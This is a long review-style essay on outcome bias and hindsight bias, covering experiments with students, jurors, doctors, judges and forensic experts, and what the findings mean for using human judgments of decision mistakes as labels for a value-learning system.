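Intelligence seems to offer little protection against outcome bias. *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (Stanovich and West, 2008) reports seven studies in which many thinking biases were uncorrelated with cognitive ability. *What intelligence tests miss*, a British Psychological Society article from Stanovich's research group, lists outcome bias among the effects that are "quite independent of intelligence" when each person sees only one version. The group studied university samples, which leave out much of the range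 of ability, so there could still be a weak relationship in the wider population. Even so, a project that selected its labellers by test scores would have little reason to expect labels free of outcome bias.

### What people take the question to mean

In everyday speech, a "bad decision" sometimes just means one that ended badly. If the subjects understood the question that way, they were reporting the result accurately, and the experiments show how people use the phrase rather than a bias in their judgment. Baron and Hershey designed their fourth experiment to address this possibility.

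Some of the figures count against this objection as a complete explanation. If people had simply been rating results, they should have put the physician whose patient died on the operating table near −3, since that is about as bad as a result can be, but the 2023 average was 0.45. The effect of forgone winnings is also hard to explain this way, because the man who took the certain $200 got the same result in both versions. A minority could still have rated the result instead of the decision. In 2023 the ratings of physicians were much more spread out after a failure than after a success (a standard deviation of 1.55 against 0.84), as one would expect if a few people condemned the decision outright while most judged it on its merits. However, disagreement about how much a death should count would produce the same pattern.

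In the fourth experiment, Baron and Hershey also asked people to predict each physician's future competence as a decision maker, on a scale from 0 to 100, as if prospective patients would use the predictions to choose a doctor. People are less likely to mistake this question for one about how the case turned out. At the end, Baron and Hershey asked whether outcomes should count, and they analysed only the ratings of people who said no. The 29 people who said outcomes should not count in rating decisions still rated physicians with good outcomes 2.90 points higher on the 60-point scale. The 25 who also said outcomes should not count in predicting competence rated those physicians 3.41 points higher out of 100. These gaps are small, but people who showed more bias on one measure also tended to show more on the other, with a correlation of 0.85. In half of the surgical cases the odds were vague,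 with a risk of 12% in one hospital study and 4% in another. This did not significantly change the size of the bias.

The main measure in the fifth experiment was an amount of money instead of a rating. The 111 subjects were students in Baron's class on thinking and decision-making. Each imagined that another student would twice choose a deck of cards for both of them, and that they would each win $20 if the card drawn was red. One deck was an ordinary one, half red and half black, and the other was a "mystery deck" with an unknown mixture. The subjects stated how much they would pay, or would need to receive, to let this student make two further choices for them. They answered once before learning about the student's choices and again after reading that the student had tried each deck and had either won both times or lost both times.

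Baron and Hershey built in a reason to prefer the loser. When the student started with the mystery deck, a red card (a win) suggested that this deck had more red cards than black, so the student should stay with it, and a black card (a loss) was a reason to switch. The student always switched, which was the better move only after a loss. Even so, of the subjects who read about a winner, 13 became more willing to hand over the choice and 1 became less willing. Of those who read about a loser, 3 became more willing and 12 less. When the student started with the ordinary deck, 5 subjects became more willing and none less after a win, and 2 became more willing and 8 less after a loss. The remaining 67 subjects didn't change their answers.

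Willingness to delegate isn't a pure measure of respect for the student's judgment, because imaginary winnings of $40 might make anyone more willing to pay a dollar or two. But a direct question about the student as a decision maker gave a similar result. Most people answered "average". Among the 23 who did not, six rated the winner above average and four below, while two rated the loser above average and 11 below. One subject wrote of a winner, "She still beat the odds", but hardly anyone else justified a change of mind by pointing to the result.

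Together, these results make it unlikely that wording alone explains the effect. The 1988 and 2023 studies got very different results on whether people think they should use outcomes. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students in their first experiment whether outcomes should count. Seven said no and one was unsure. Those seven still showed the bias, as did all four students who believed they had ignored the outcomes. In the fourth experiment, only four of 33 people said that outcomes should count both in rating a decision and in predicting competence.

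Aiyer and colleagues asked everyone whether they should take the outcome into account, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"). The average was 4.44 among people who had read about a success and 4.20 among those who had read about a failure. Only 44 people, about 6%, answered 1 or 2. They still rated successes higher than failures, with averages of 1.71 and 0.96, a *d* of 0.64. With so few people, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.21 to 1.08.

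Differences in procedure may explain as much of the disagreement as differences in the samples. The 1988 students had just rated the same decisions with both endings, so they could easily see that only luck had changed. Those in the fourth experiment also had to give reasons for their answer to a question specifically about "the quality of the decision". The 2023 participants had seen only one ending, had just confirmed that they remembered it, and answered a question about "evaluating the decisions". Some may have been defending the rating they had just given. Others may have thought that "taking the outcome into account" meant considering what an operation might lead to, which any sensible person would do.

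It is also doubtful that people were applying the principle they endorsed. In an analysis in the supplement to *Outcomes affect evaluations of decision quality*, belief in the importance of outcomes accounts for almost none of the bias, and beliefs about how responsible the chooser was account for none. The belief that most people would have made the same choice, which was more common after a success, accounts for about 15%. But this kind of analysis can miss a real influence if people who believe outcomes matter rated successes higher *and* failures lower than others did, because the two differences would cancel out. A more direct check is to compare the gap between ratings of successes and failures. It was 0.75 points among the 44 people who rejected the principle and 1.11 in the whole sample, so endorsing it may add something to the bias, though 44 people are too few to be sure.

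The 2023 answers strengthen the case for outcome-dependent labels, which looked weak while people themselves rejected the practice. Most of the online participants would apparently have stood by such labels, and they are closer to the people who would produce labels in large numbers.

But a value learner needs to infer what the patient wanted and how well he pursued it, and his death doesn't change either one. A defender of the labels could respond by counting only the verdicts that people would stand by after seeing both endings. Judging by the 1988 evidence, most people would then say that the outcome should not count.

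## Experiments on hindsight bias and what the chooser could have foreseen

Observers who aren't told the odds have to guess how risky a decision looked beforehand, and they already know what happened. Baruch Fischhoff studied this problem for his doctorate. In the collection *Judgment and Decision Making*, he recalls that Roberta Wohlstetter's book on Pearl Harbor strongly influenced him. The book described how hindsight led people to blame the navy commander, Kimmel, for missing signals that were hard to distinguish from noise before the attack.

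### Four endings to one war

Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, reported three experiments with students in Israel. In the first, they read a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know about. One passage described the campaign the British began against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were brave and their raiding tactics suited the mountains, while the older British commanders were used to fighting on the plains. The students then assigned probabilities adding up to 100% to four possible outcomes.

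One group learned no ending. Each of four other groups read an extra sentence that presented one of the endings as what had really happened, so three of those groups received a false ending. Everyone was supposed to judge the probabilities from the information in the passage. These are the averages for the English-speaking students, with 20 people in each group:

| Ending | Probability from students told no ending | Probability from students told that this ending happened |
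|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, using four events, and compared the two kinds of estimate for 24 endings. In all 24 cases, people who believed that an ending had happened gave it a higher average probability. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points, and the odds they gave it roughly doubled. Very few people thought that the reported ending had been certain, but most still overrated its probability.

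The ending also changed which facts seemed important. According to the passage, British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale of relevance, Hebrew-speaking students rated this fact 4.28 if they knew no ending, 5.78 if they believed that the British had won, and 4.11 if they believed that the Gurkhas had.

These results do not prove that anyone made an error. A student who hears that the Gurkhas won may have learned something about mountain warfare that helps them read the passage better. That is Hedden's second defence of hindsight, and Fischhoff allowed for something like it in 1975. His other two experiments are harder to explain this way. In the second, 80 students learned an ending and then had to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still gave the reported ending an average of 9.2 points more than the students who hadn't known it.

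In the third experiment, 94 students had to guess the answers of students elsewhere who did not know the ending. Few experiments in half a century of research on hindsight bias come closer to the position of someone judging a stranger's decision. On average, participants' guesses of the probability that the other students had given an ending were 8.7 points higher if they had been told that ending than if they had been told none. Participants who had been told an ending also expected the other students to have recognised the importance of facts that looked important only in hindsight. Even if participants had learned something about mountain warfare from the ending, the other students could not have, because they never heard it.

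### Recalling a forecast and judging a stranger

*Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) distinguishes two ways of measuring the bias. In one, the memory design, people make a forecast, learn the result, and then try to recall their forecast. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth used this design to study forecasts about President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Before the trips, people estimated the chances of events such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not.

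The hypothetical design uses separate groups, one of which knows the result and has to imagine not knowing it. The Gurkha experiments used this design. Someone who judges another person's decision is usually in the same position as the group that knows the result, because they first hear about the case after the outcome, such as a patient's death. They have no earlier forecast to remember or look up, so they have to work out what they would have thought.

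Roese and Vohs also separate three components of hindsight bias:

- *Memory distortion* is misremembering an earlier forecast ("I said it would happen").
- *Inevitability* is the belief that circumstances made the event bound to happen ("It had to happen").
- *Foreseeability* is the belief that one could have predicted it oneself ("I knew it would happen").

They arrange these as levels, with foreseeability at the top, but admit that there is little evidence for this arrangement so far. An observer who made no forecast can't misremember one, so memory distortion matters less than the other two when observers label someone else's decision a mistake. Observers who believe "I would have known" will condemn the chooser only if they also assume that the chooser would have known. Fischhoff's third experiment suggests that people do assume this. Participants' guesses about other students closely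 resembled what students in the earlier experiments had said about themselves.

The chooser may instead underestimate how foreseeable a bad outcome was. Roese and Vohs suggest that after a failure in something they controlled, people protect their self-esteem by insisting that they could never have seen it coming. Bystanders have no such reason to deny foresight and can flatter themselves by claiming it. For instance, Israeli supporters of Benjamin Netanyahu showed more hindsight bias after his election defeat in 1999 than his opponents did. Roese and Vohs offer this account partly to reconcile conflicting studies, so it is not settled. Fischhoff had worried about decision-makers who look back, find the disaster obvious, and blame themselves for ignoring it. If Roese and Vohs are right, a surgeon may underrate how foreseeable a patient's death was while an outside reviewer overrates it, and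 averaging their judgments would not reliably give the correct answer.

### The size of the effect

Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a small average effect, a correlation of *r* = .17. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found an average *d* of 0.39, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.42. The two figures are closer than they look. For two groups of equal size,

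d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

so a correlation of .17 corresponds to a *d* of about 0.35. If estimates follow bell curves, a *d* of 0.39 means that a randomly chosen person who knows the outcome will give it a higher probability than one who doesn't about 61% of the time. That is a weaker effect than the outcome bias in the 2023 bypass study.

The average covers different kinds of tasks. Both analyses found larger effects with "almanac" questions, which ask for facts such as the distance from Minneapolis to Chicago. Guilbault and colleagues found smaller effects with real events and case histories, and with outcomes that were good or bad rather than neutral. People mostly look for mistakes in real cases that ended well or badly, so the average probably overstates how far hindsight shifts their estimates in those cases. In the 1991 analysis, the size of the bias also varied with familiarity with the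 task. But Guilbault and colleagues, who used a tighter definition of expertise and more studies, found no relation between expertise and the size of the bias.

A small shift in probability matters only if it changes someone's decision. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham calculated that hindsight bias might change no one's decision in some conditions and the decisions of at most 7% to 27% of people in others, depending on how familiar the task was and what people learned about the outcome.

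More recent attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment have had conflicting results. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, ran it with 890 people and found an average *d* of 0.60. They also repeated a 1977 experiment in which people learn a first result and then judge what will happen in future, and found a *d* of 0.40 among 608 people. Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), in *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study*, ran Fischhoff's second experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference between the groups. Pooling all their comparisons gave a *d* of only 0.12. Their reported confidence interval, 0.07 to 0.37, is oddly asymmetric around 0.12, so one of these numbers may be a misprint.

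A catalogue of replications of Fischhoff (1975) lists another failed replication, by Pinto in 2024. Pinto also looked for a link with depressive symptoms, as the Brazilian study did, so this may be an earlier report of the same data. The average of the 2021 and 2025 results, weighted by sample size, is about 0.44, close to the 2004 figure. That average isn't a safe guide, because 0.60 and 0.12 are far apart for two runs of the same experiment. Differences in translation, population or how carefully people read the passages could all have contributed. The evidence for hindsight bias doesn't depend on this one experiment, but the size of the bias in a new group of labellers is hard to predict.

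### Why people cannot set the outcome aside

In his retrospective *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff attributes the bias to people not realising how much an event has changed the way they see the world. Psychologists have several explanations for how this change happens.

The simplest explanation is anchoring. Someone who knows the Gurkhas won may estimate how likely that was by starting from 100% and looking for reasons to go lower. People usually stop adjusting too soon, so the estimate ends up too high. Anchoring would explain the inflated probabilities, but it does not by itself explain the changes in relevance, such as why British caution should look more important after a British victory.

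Fischhoff preferred the idea that people immediately fit the ending into everything else they know, so that it all makes sense. He compared thinking backwards from an outcome to solving a maze from the exit, which can hide the places where someone starting at the entrance might get lost. Roese and Vohs call this sensemaking and report that better stories produce more hindsight bias. Surprising outcomes can also increase it, but only if people find an explanation that removes the surprise. In one study, people read about a romantic encounter, and some learned that it ended in rape. A week later, those people misremembered details in ways that fitted the ending.

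According to Roese and Vohs, thinking only about a different result weakens the sense that the actual one had to happen. But a thought such as "if she had trained harder, she would have won" also supplies a cause for the defeat, which can make the defeat seem more predictable. Reviewers of a failed operation who ask what the surgeon should have done instead are looking for that kind of cause, and finding one may make the failure seem more predictable to them.

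A third explanation is that hindsight bias is a side effect of useful learning. Groß, Kreis and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Updating in Real-World Estimation*, studied estimates of quantities such as the populations of countries. People who learned some of the true values remembered their earlier estimates as closer to the truth than they had been, but they also became better at estimating values they had not learned. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* reports that, in the second experiment, people's memories of their estimates shifted even when they had learned only the values of other objects of the same kind. Anchoring on the right answer can't explain that shift, because they had never seen the right answer. Their general knowledge had improved, and they used it to reconstruct their earlier estimates.

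All three explanations can be partly true, though the third may matter more for almanac questions than for stories about wars or operations. The learning account helps explain why people failed when Fischhoff asked them to ignore the ending. On that account, their knowledge had changed and they could no longer consult the old version.

### From probability to a verdict of negligence

American law has a formula for deciding whether someone took enough care, which Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A person who leaves out a precaution is negligent if the precaution would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability:

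B < P × L

Here B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. The court has to use the probability as it appeared before the accident, which hindsight makes hard to estimate.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested the formula on 76 Stanford undergraduates, who watched slides and listened to actors for about 30 minutes. The story was about a new drawbridge in Duluth. In winter, ice or a loose boat could get stuck under the bridge and dam the river. The city could employ an operator for $100,000 a year to raise the bridge in time, and a flood would cause about $1 million of damage, so the operator was worth hiring only if the annual probability of a preventable flood was above 10%. Witnesses testified that the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years, though never as high as the bridge. They disagreed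 about how often boats broke loose in winter.

Some students heard the evidence as members of a planning committee, before any flood. Others heard the same evidence as jurors, after the city had decided against an operator and a barge had jammed under the bridge, flooding a bakery. In a third version, the judge also warned the jurors about hindsight and asked them to think of other ways events could have turned out.

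| Version | Question | Answered yes |
|---|---|---|
| Committee, before any flood | Should the city hire an operator? | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Jury, after the flood | Is the city liable for not hiring one? | 15 of 26 (57.7%) |
| Jury, after the flood, with the warning | Is the city liable for not hiring one? | 14 of 25 (56.0%) |

About three quarters of the committee members made the choice that most jurors called negligent. Unlike the average ratings of the bypass decision, these figures show how often a yes-or-no verdict changes. If the groups were otherwise alike, about a third of people would have answered differently after the flood, but with so few students, the true figure could plausibly be from about 11% to 54%.

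The probability estimates differed much less than the verdicts. The averages that Kamin and Rachlinski report imply that the typical estimate was about 9% on the committee and 13% on the juries, on either side of the 10% threshold. Suppose hindsight doubles the judged odds of a flood, as it did on average for the endings in Fischhoff's first experiment. A juror who would have put the risk at 6% beforehand will then put it at about 11% and find the city negligent, while one who would have said 3% will say about 6% and still find for the city. Hindsight bias therefore distorts verdicts most when the decision was close, which is also when a value learner would most need a label.

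Several things besides hindsight bias could have contributed to the result. Students might be more willing to make a city compensate a bakery than to spend public money on a precaution, although their instructions tied both decisions to the same 10%. Some may also have decided on liability first and then chosen a probability to match. In terms of Baron and Hershey's diagram, the flood may have affected those verdicts directly. Among people who wanted the operator or found the city liable, the average estimate was about 16% on the committee and 18% on the juries, not a significant difference. Among the rest, it was about 7% in both. Kamin and Rachlinski concede that they can't tell from these figures whether the verdict or the probability came first.

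A few jurors could have raised their estimates for good reasons. Someone evenly divided between an annual risk of 5% and one of 15%, two of the most popular answers in the study, should be 75% confident in the higher figure after one flood. Their overall estimate should then rise from 10% to 12.5%. That would be a sensible answer to the question on the form, which was about the probability of a preventable flood "in any year". But the judge had told the jurors to decide liability on the information available when the city made its choice, which did not include the flood. A juror with a sound estimate of the risk could therefore still misjudge the city's liability.

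### Blame with and without inflated odds

The Duluth study measured only a probability and a verdict. Kneer and Skoczeń (2023) asked about the steps between them in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*. Their 169 online participants read about Ms Russel, a strawberry farmer whose workers live beside a river that flooded two years ago. She has protected the houses in previous years, but this year she expects no flood and spends the money on new kitchens instead. In one ending the river stays low, and in the other a downpour "that nobody saw coming" floods the houses, killing a worker and his two children.

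Participants rated how likely a flood had objectively been and whether Ms Russel had good reasons to expect no flood. They then rated whether she should have been aware of a substantial risk, which was the measure of negligence, and how much blame and punishment she deserved. All of these ratings were harsher when the flood occurred. People thought she had weaker reasons for her confidence, even though they had read that nobody saw the storm coming.

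Kneer and Skoczeń used mediation analysis, a statistical method, to estimate how much of the outcome's effect on blame and punishment passed through judgments of probability and negligence. Most of the effect on blame did. The flood made people think that Ms Russel had had less reason to feel safe, so they judged her more negligent and blamed her more. The remaining direct effect was not statistically significant. For punishment, judgments of probability and negligence accounted for only about a third of the effect, and the other two thirds was direct. In a second scenario, about a driver who speeds through a junction, about three quarters of the effect on punishment was direct. Nobes and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion about people who cause accidents. Perceived negligence explained most of the effect of outcomes on judgments of blame and wrongness, but outcomes also had a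 strong direct effect on punishment.

Mediation analysis has the same weakness as the Duluth figures. Participants gave all their ratings after learning the outcome, so someone who was already angry with Ms Russel could have exaggerated the risk to justify it. An experiment that fixes the probability is a better test. Kneer and Skoczeń therefore gave another group the same story with an extra detail, in which the case goes to court and an expert witness puts the chance of a flood that year at 5%. The table shows the size of the gap between the two endings, as Cohen's *d*:

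| Judgment | No expert | Expert states 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Objective probability of a flood | 0.66 | 0.10 |
| Her reasons for expecting no flood | 0.78 | 0.25 |
| Negligence | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Blame | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Punishment | 1.18 | 0.63 |

With the expert, the gaps in the first three rows were no longer statistically significant, but those for blame and punishment remained significant. About half of the effect on blame remained, so the direct effect seems to be larger than it appeared in the mediation analysis. More remained in the driving scenario, where the gap in blame fell only from 0.52 to 0.40 and the gap in punishment from 1.45 to 1.12. Comparisons between separate groups of this size are imprecise, and some of the remaining effect on blame may have come through small differences in perceived negligence.

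More than half of the participants put the probability of a flood above 5% despite what the expert said, so disbelief in stated odds may be common. But participants doubted the expert nearly equally whether or not the flood came, so their disbelief can't explain much of the difference in blame.

Kneer and Skoczeń also tried joint evaluation, with 84 people each judging both a farmer whose houses flooded and one whose houses did not. Allowing for small slips with the on-screen slider, about 80% gave the two farmers the same probabilities. More than 60% assigned them the same blame, but only 49% assigned the same punishment. Kneer and Skoczeń conclude that most people do not think an outcome should affect judgments of probability or negligence, that this is probably true of blame as well, and that punishment is different.

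The comparison is less decisive for probability than it looks. Someone who reasonably learned about rivers from the flood would apply the lesson to both farms, since the two stories are otherwise the same, and would also give equal ratings. Equal ratings show that people see no difference between the two farmers' risks, but not how much a single flood should change the estimate of someone who hears about only one farm. Fischhoff's third experiment gives stronger evidence of error because it asked participants what uninformed people had actually said.

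The two routes affect mistake labels differently. If a labeller has to decide whether Ms Russel "should have known", hindsight bias alone can lead to the wrong answer, and the labeller may then infer that she saw a serious danger and cared little about her workers. Giving the labeller reliable odds would remove much of this error. It would help less when the labeller judges her choice overall, because outcome bias appeared in the bypass studies even when the odds were stated.

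## Expert verdicts and judgments with real consequences

Most participants in these experiments were students or people recruited online, with nothing at stake. Someone who wanted better labels for which decisions were mistakes might hire professionals who review decisions for a living, or give observers a financial reason to judge carefully. Researchers have studied both groups, and others have looked for outcome bias in records of real decisions by coaches, doctors and company boards.

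### Doctors reviewing doctors

Medicine already collects expert judgments that are close to mistake labels. In 1985 the American Society of Anesthesiologists began a study of closed malpractice claims, in which independent reviewers judged whether substandard care had contributed to an injury. According to *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*, a meeting report from the patient-safety foundation APSF, the investigators also checked whether the reviewers introduced bias.

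Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, took 21 real cases and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. They divided the original and altered versions at random into two sets and gave them to 112 practising anaesthesiologists who did not know the purpose of the study. The reviewers rated the care in each case as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge, using their own idea of reasonable and prudent practice.

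The share of "appropriate care" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when an injury changed from temporary to permanent, and rose by 28 points when it changed from permanent to temporary. The difference was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 pairs.

Caplan and colleagues swapped the injuries in both directions, and the same file got better ratings when its permanent injury was changed to a temporary one. Differences in care cannot explain that improvement. They could explain the harsher ratings of permanent injuries in the original files, where those patients may really have had worse care and reviewers could have been right to judge it more harshly.

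These verdicts are categorical, so they can only be compared roughly with ratings on a scale. Suppose that reviewers' opinions of a case follow a bell curve and that they call the care appropriate if their opinion is above some cut-off. To move 30% of them across the cut-off, the outcome has to shift the average opinion by at least 0.77 standard deviations. Aiyer and colleagues found an effect of the same size when online participants judged a patient's decision to have a bypass operation, and a larger one, 1.10, when they judged a physician's decision. The studies compared different outcomes (permanent or temporary injury in one, failed or successful surgery in the other), but the comparison gives no sign that the anaesthesiologists were much less biased than lay people.

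Some of the shift may have been reasonable inference. A case summary leaves out details, and permanent brain damage, for example, might suggest that the patient went without oxygen for longer because the anaesthesiologist reacted slowly. Reviewers who thought they knew too little could answer "impossible to judge", so a fall in "appropriate" ratings doesn't necessarily mean that more of them condemned the care. Because every patient had been harmed, the study doesn't show how reviewers would have judged the same care if it had done no harm.

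A survey of primary care doctors and specialists found a much weaker effect of outcome. The doctors read about malpractice cases in primary care, with key quotations from the medical experts on each side, and said whether the patient should have been referred to a specialist. In three closed cases, 47%, 78% and 88% of the primary care doctors said they would have made a different referral decision from the defendant's. Changing the patient's outcome hardly altered the referral percentages, but changing how the patient first presented altered them substantially.

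The question asked may partly explain the contrast with the anaesthesiologists. Asking whether a patient should have been referred directs attention to the symptoms, whereas asking about "appropriate care" leaves reviewers to choose their own standard. The survey respondents were also given both sides' expert arguments, which may have mattered. Only about half to two thirds of the doctors returned the questionnaire. Where 88% already disagreed with the defendant, a worse outcome could not have raised that share much.

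### Judges

The law often requires judges to ignore what happened after the decision they are reviewing. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001), in *Inside the Judicial Mind*, gave federal magistrate judges a case about a prisoner who had sued over negligent medical treatment. The trial court dismissed his claim. Because he had brought similar claims before, it also ordered him to get the chief judge's permission before filing any more. He appealed.

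Each judge learned, at random, that the appeals court had upheld the order, cancelled it, or sent the case back for a milder sanction. The judges then had to say which of these results had been most likely on the facts. *Blinking on the Bench*, which Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2007) published later, gives the percentages for each group, from which one can work out how often judges picked a result they had heard about and how often they picked one they had not:

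| Result of the appeal | Picked by judges told it had happened | Picked by judges told something else |
|---|---|---|
| Order upheld | 44 of 54 (81.5%) | 38 of 111 (34.2%) |
| Order cancelled | 28 of 54 (51.9%) | 18 of 111 (16.2%) |
| Milder sanction | 22 of 57 (38.6%) | 15 of 108 (13.9%) |

If the news had made no difference, the percentages in the middle column would add up to about 100. They add up to 172.

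This experiment tested hindsight bias rather than outcome bias, because nobody rated the trial court's order. It is also less clear evidence of error than it looks. The judges had to say which result was "most likely to have occurred", and a judge who took that literally could have repeated the result given in the case materials. Most of those told about the milder sanction chose a different result, however, so they cannot all have read the question that way. A judge who was unsure of the law could also have learned from the appeals court's decision, because that court is an authority on when a sanction goes too far. Hedden makes this point about observers who have all the evidence but do not know what it supports.

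In another experiment that Guthrie and colleagues describe, the outcome had no detectable effect. In the scenario, a police officer outside a rock concert saw a nervous, well-dressed man get out of a BMW and fiddle with something in the boot. Half an hour later, the officer went to close one of the car's windows and noticed a smell. He believed it was burnt methamphetamine, based on a demonstration at a training session several years earlier. Inside the car he could see eye drops, a local map and some empty beer cans, but no drugs.

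In one experiment, some judges had to decide whether to grant a police officer a warrant to search the boot of a car. Others read that he had searched it without a warrant and found ten pounds of methamphetamine and a gun used in a murder that day, and they had to decide whether the prosecution could use this evidence. Both decisions depended on whether the officer had probable cause, meaning good enough grounds for a search. Of the judges who did not know what was in the boot, 23.9% thought he had probable cause, compared with 27.7% of those who knew, a difference that was not statistically significant. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2017), in *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers*, report that a series of such experiments on probable cause found no effect of hindsight.

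Deciding whether the officer had good enough grounds is very similar to deciding whether to label a choice a mistake, so this null result is encouraging. Guthrie and colleagues suggest that the result depends on the area of law. The law on searches is an intricate set of rules that judges know well, so they may have worked through the precedents instead of estimating a probability. Guthrie and colleagues also point out that they asked for a ruling here, but only for a prediction in the appeal case. A project that labels everyday choices would have no comparable body of rules to give its labellers.

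However, the two groups of judges faced slightly different decisions. One group decided whether to approve a search in advance, and the other decided whether to excuse a search that the officer had already made without a warrant. If judges are stricter about searches without a warrant, that could have hidden some hindsight bias.

Judges do not seem good at ignoring information in general. Rachlinski and Wistrich describe an experiment in which Arizona judges read about a sexual assault trial. Of those who read only the admissible evidence, 49% convicted. Others also read a statement about the complainant's sexual history, which Arizona law excludes. Most ruled it inadmissible, but only 20% of those judges convicted. Rachlinski and Wistrich also see no sign in the research that judges reason less intuitively as they gain experience or specialise. However, W. Kip Viscusi found little evidence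 of hindsight bias among judges attending a conference on law and economics.

Another test suggests that experts often misjudge how strongly an accident points to negligence. Guthrie and colleagues asked magistrate judges about a barrel that fell on a passer-by at a warehouse. Workers there secure one barrel in 1,000 negligently. Those barrels break loose 90% of the time, while safely secured barrels break loose 1% of the time. Out of 100,000 barrels, workers secure 100 negligently, and 90 of those fall. They secure the other 99,900 safely, and 999 of those fall. Negligence therefore accounts for 90 of the 1,089 falls, or 8.3%.

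About 40% of the judges correctly put the probability of negligence between 0 and 25%, and a similar number put it above 75%. They still did better than doctors, fewer than 20% of whom solved a nearly identical medical problem. The barrel's fall is strong evidence of negligence, since it raises the probability from 0.1% to 8.3%, but negligence remains unlikely. An expert may therefore be right to think worse of a decision-maker after an accident, but still judge them much too harshly.

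### Forensic experts and beginners

Unlike these studies, *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts* (Weber, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) tested experts and lay people on the same case about another person's conduct. The participants were 52 first-year psychology students and 49 psychologists and psychiatrists who worked regularly with offenders. Everyone read half a page about a young man who had murdered his mother and seemed a fairly low risk. Some also read that he went on to commit a violent offence. They all then rated his risk of reoffending at the time of his release, from 0 ("no risk") to 100 ("very high risk").

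| Group | Average rating without the later offence | Average rating with the later offence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 57.4 | 78.5 | 21.1 |
| Professionals | 44.6 | 49.7 | 5.1 |

The students showed significant hindsight bias, but the professionals did not. Students told to disregard the later offence gave ratings close to those of students who never heard of it. Weber and colleagues think forensic training may protect against the bias, partly because peers, lawyers and judges scrutinise experts' assessments. Eighty-five percent of the professionals said they were aware of cognitive bias in forensic work, compared with 37% of the students.

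But the study is too small to establish that experts are less biased. The two groups that the table compares included only 36 professionals, and the true effect of the later offence on their ratings could plausibly be anything from a fall of 10 points to a rise of 20. The students' figure is just outside that range. Weber and colleagues analysed students and professionals separately. By their figures, the difference between the two effects is about 17 points, with a standard error of nearly 10, which is not quite significant by the usual standard. The students and professionals also differed in age, sex and education, and everyone judged the same case.

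Even if the difference between students and professionals is real, it may partly reflect the professionals' knowledge rather than resistance to bias. A student who can't estimate risk from a case history can learn something from the later offence, while a professional who already knows how often such men reoffend has less to learn. But if the ratings are treated as percentages, a rise as large as the average one would be justified only if a student had thought the risk equally likely to be 23% or 93%. Few students can have been that uncertain, so they probably did overreact.

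Earlier research is mixed on whether expertise reduces hindsight bias. Besides the null result in Guilbault and colleagues' meta-analysis, Weber and colleagues cite a 2007 study by LeBourgeois and others, in which psychiatrists with forensic training were less prone to the bias than other psychiatrists, and a 2017 study by Knoll and Arkes, in which expertise made it worse. Weber and colleagues suggest that the findings conflict partly because the studies define expertise differently. The 2017 study counted people as more expert if they had just received information on the topic or rated their own knowledge highly, which may produce confidence without much practice. If so, practice at the exact task may help where general knowledge of the field does not. The anaesthesiologists' results don't fit that idea well, because they were judging work they did themselves.

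### Paying for the verdict

These professionals were judging written cases, but economists have run experiments in which both the decision and the verdict on it cost people money. They usually use "agent" for the person who makes the decision and "principal" for the person the agent acts for.

In one experiment at Tilburg University, 134 students took part in pairs. One student, the agent, divided 100 points of the other's money between a safe option, which returned the amount invested, and a gamble, which had a one-in-three chance of returning 3.5 times the stake and otherwise lost all of it. The gamble gained about 17% on average. The other student, the principal, then decided how much of a separate 100 points to give the agent as a reward. Each pair played five rounds, which gave principals a reason to reward the kind of choice they wanted to see again.

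All the principals saw how much the agent had risked. Those who also saw the result gave an average of 28.8 points when the gamble paid off and 10.5 when it failed. Those who had to decide before seeing the result gave almost the same amount in both cases (18.7 and 18.9 points). Unlike the bypass studies, this experiment can separate the effect of success from that of failure. Compared with rewards decided without knowing the result, success added about ten points and failure took away about eight.

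Wealth alone does not explain the winners' generosity, because principals who lost the gamble did not give more when the agent had risked little, even though they had more left. In a second experiment, which removed any reason to share winnings, people who had strongly disliked an investment before they knew the result became satisfied with it once it paid off. In a third, principals told agents how much to invest, and were happier with agents who ignored the request and got lucky than with agents who followed it and lost. The first experiment shows that the bias persists when it costs people a little money, but a point was worth only one euro cent, so it is weak evidence about larger costs.

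Brownback and Kuhn (2019), in *Understanding Outcome Bias*, studied punishment instead of rewards. Agents exerted effort by spending money to improve the principal's chance of winning a prize. Luck then decided whether the principal won. The principal saw exactly how much effort the agent had made and could pay to punish the agent. Partners changed every round, so nobody could build a reputation.

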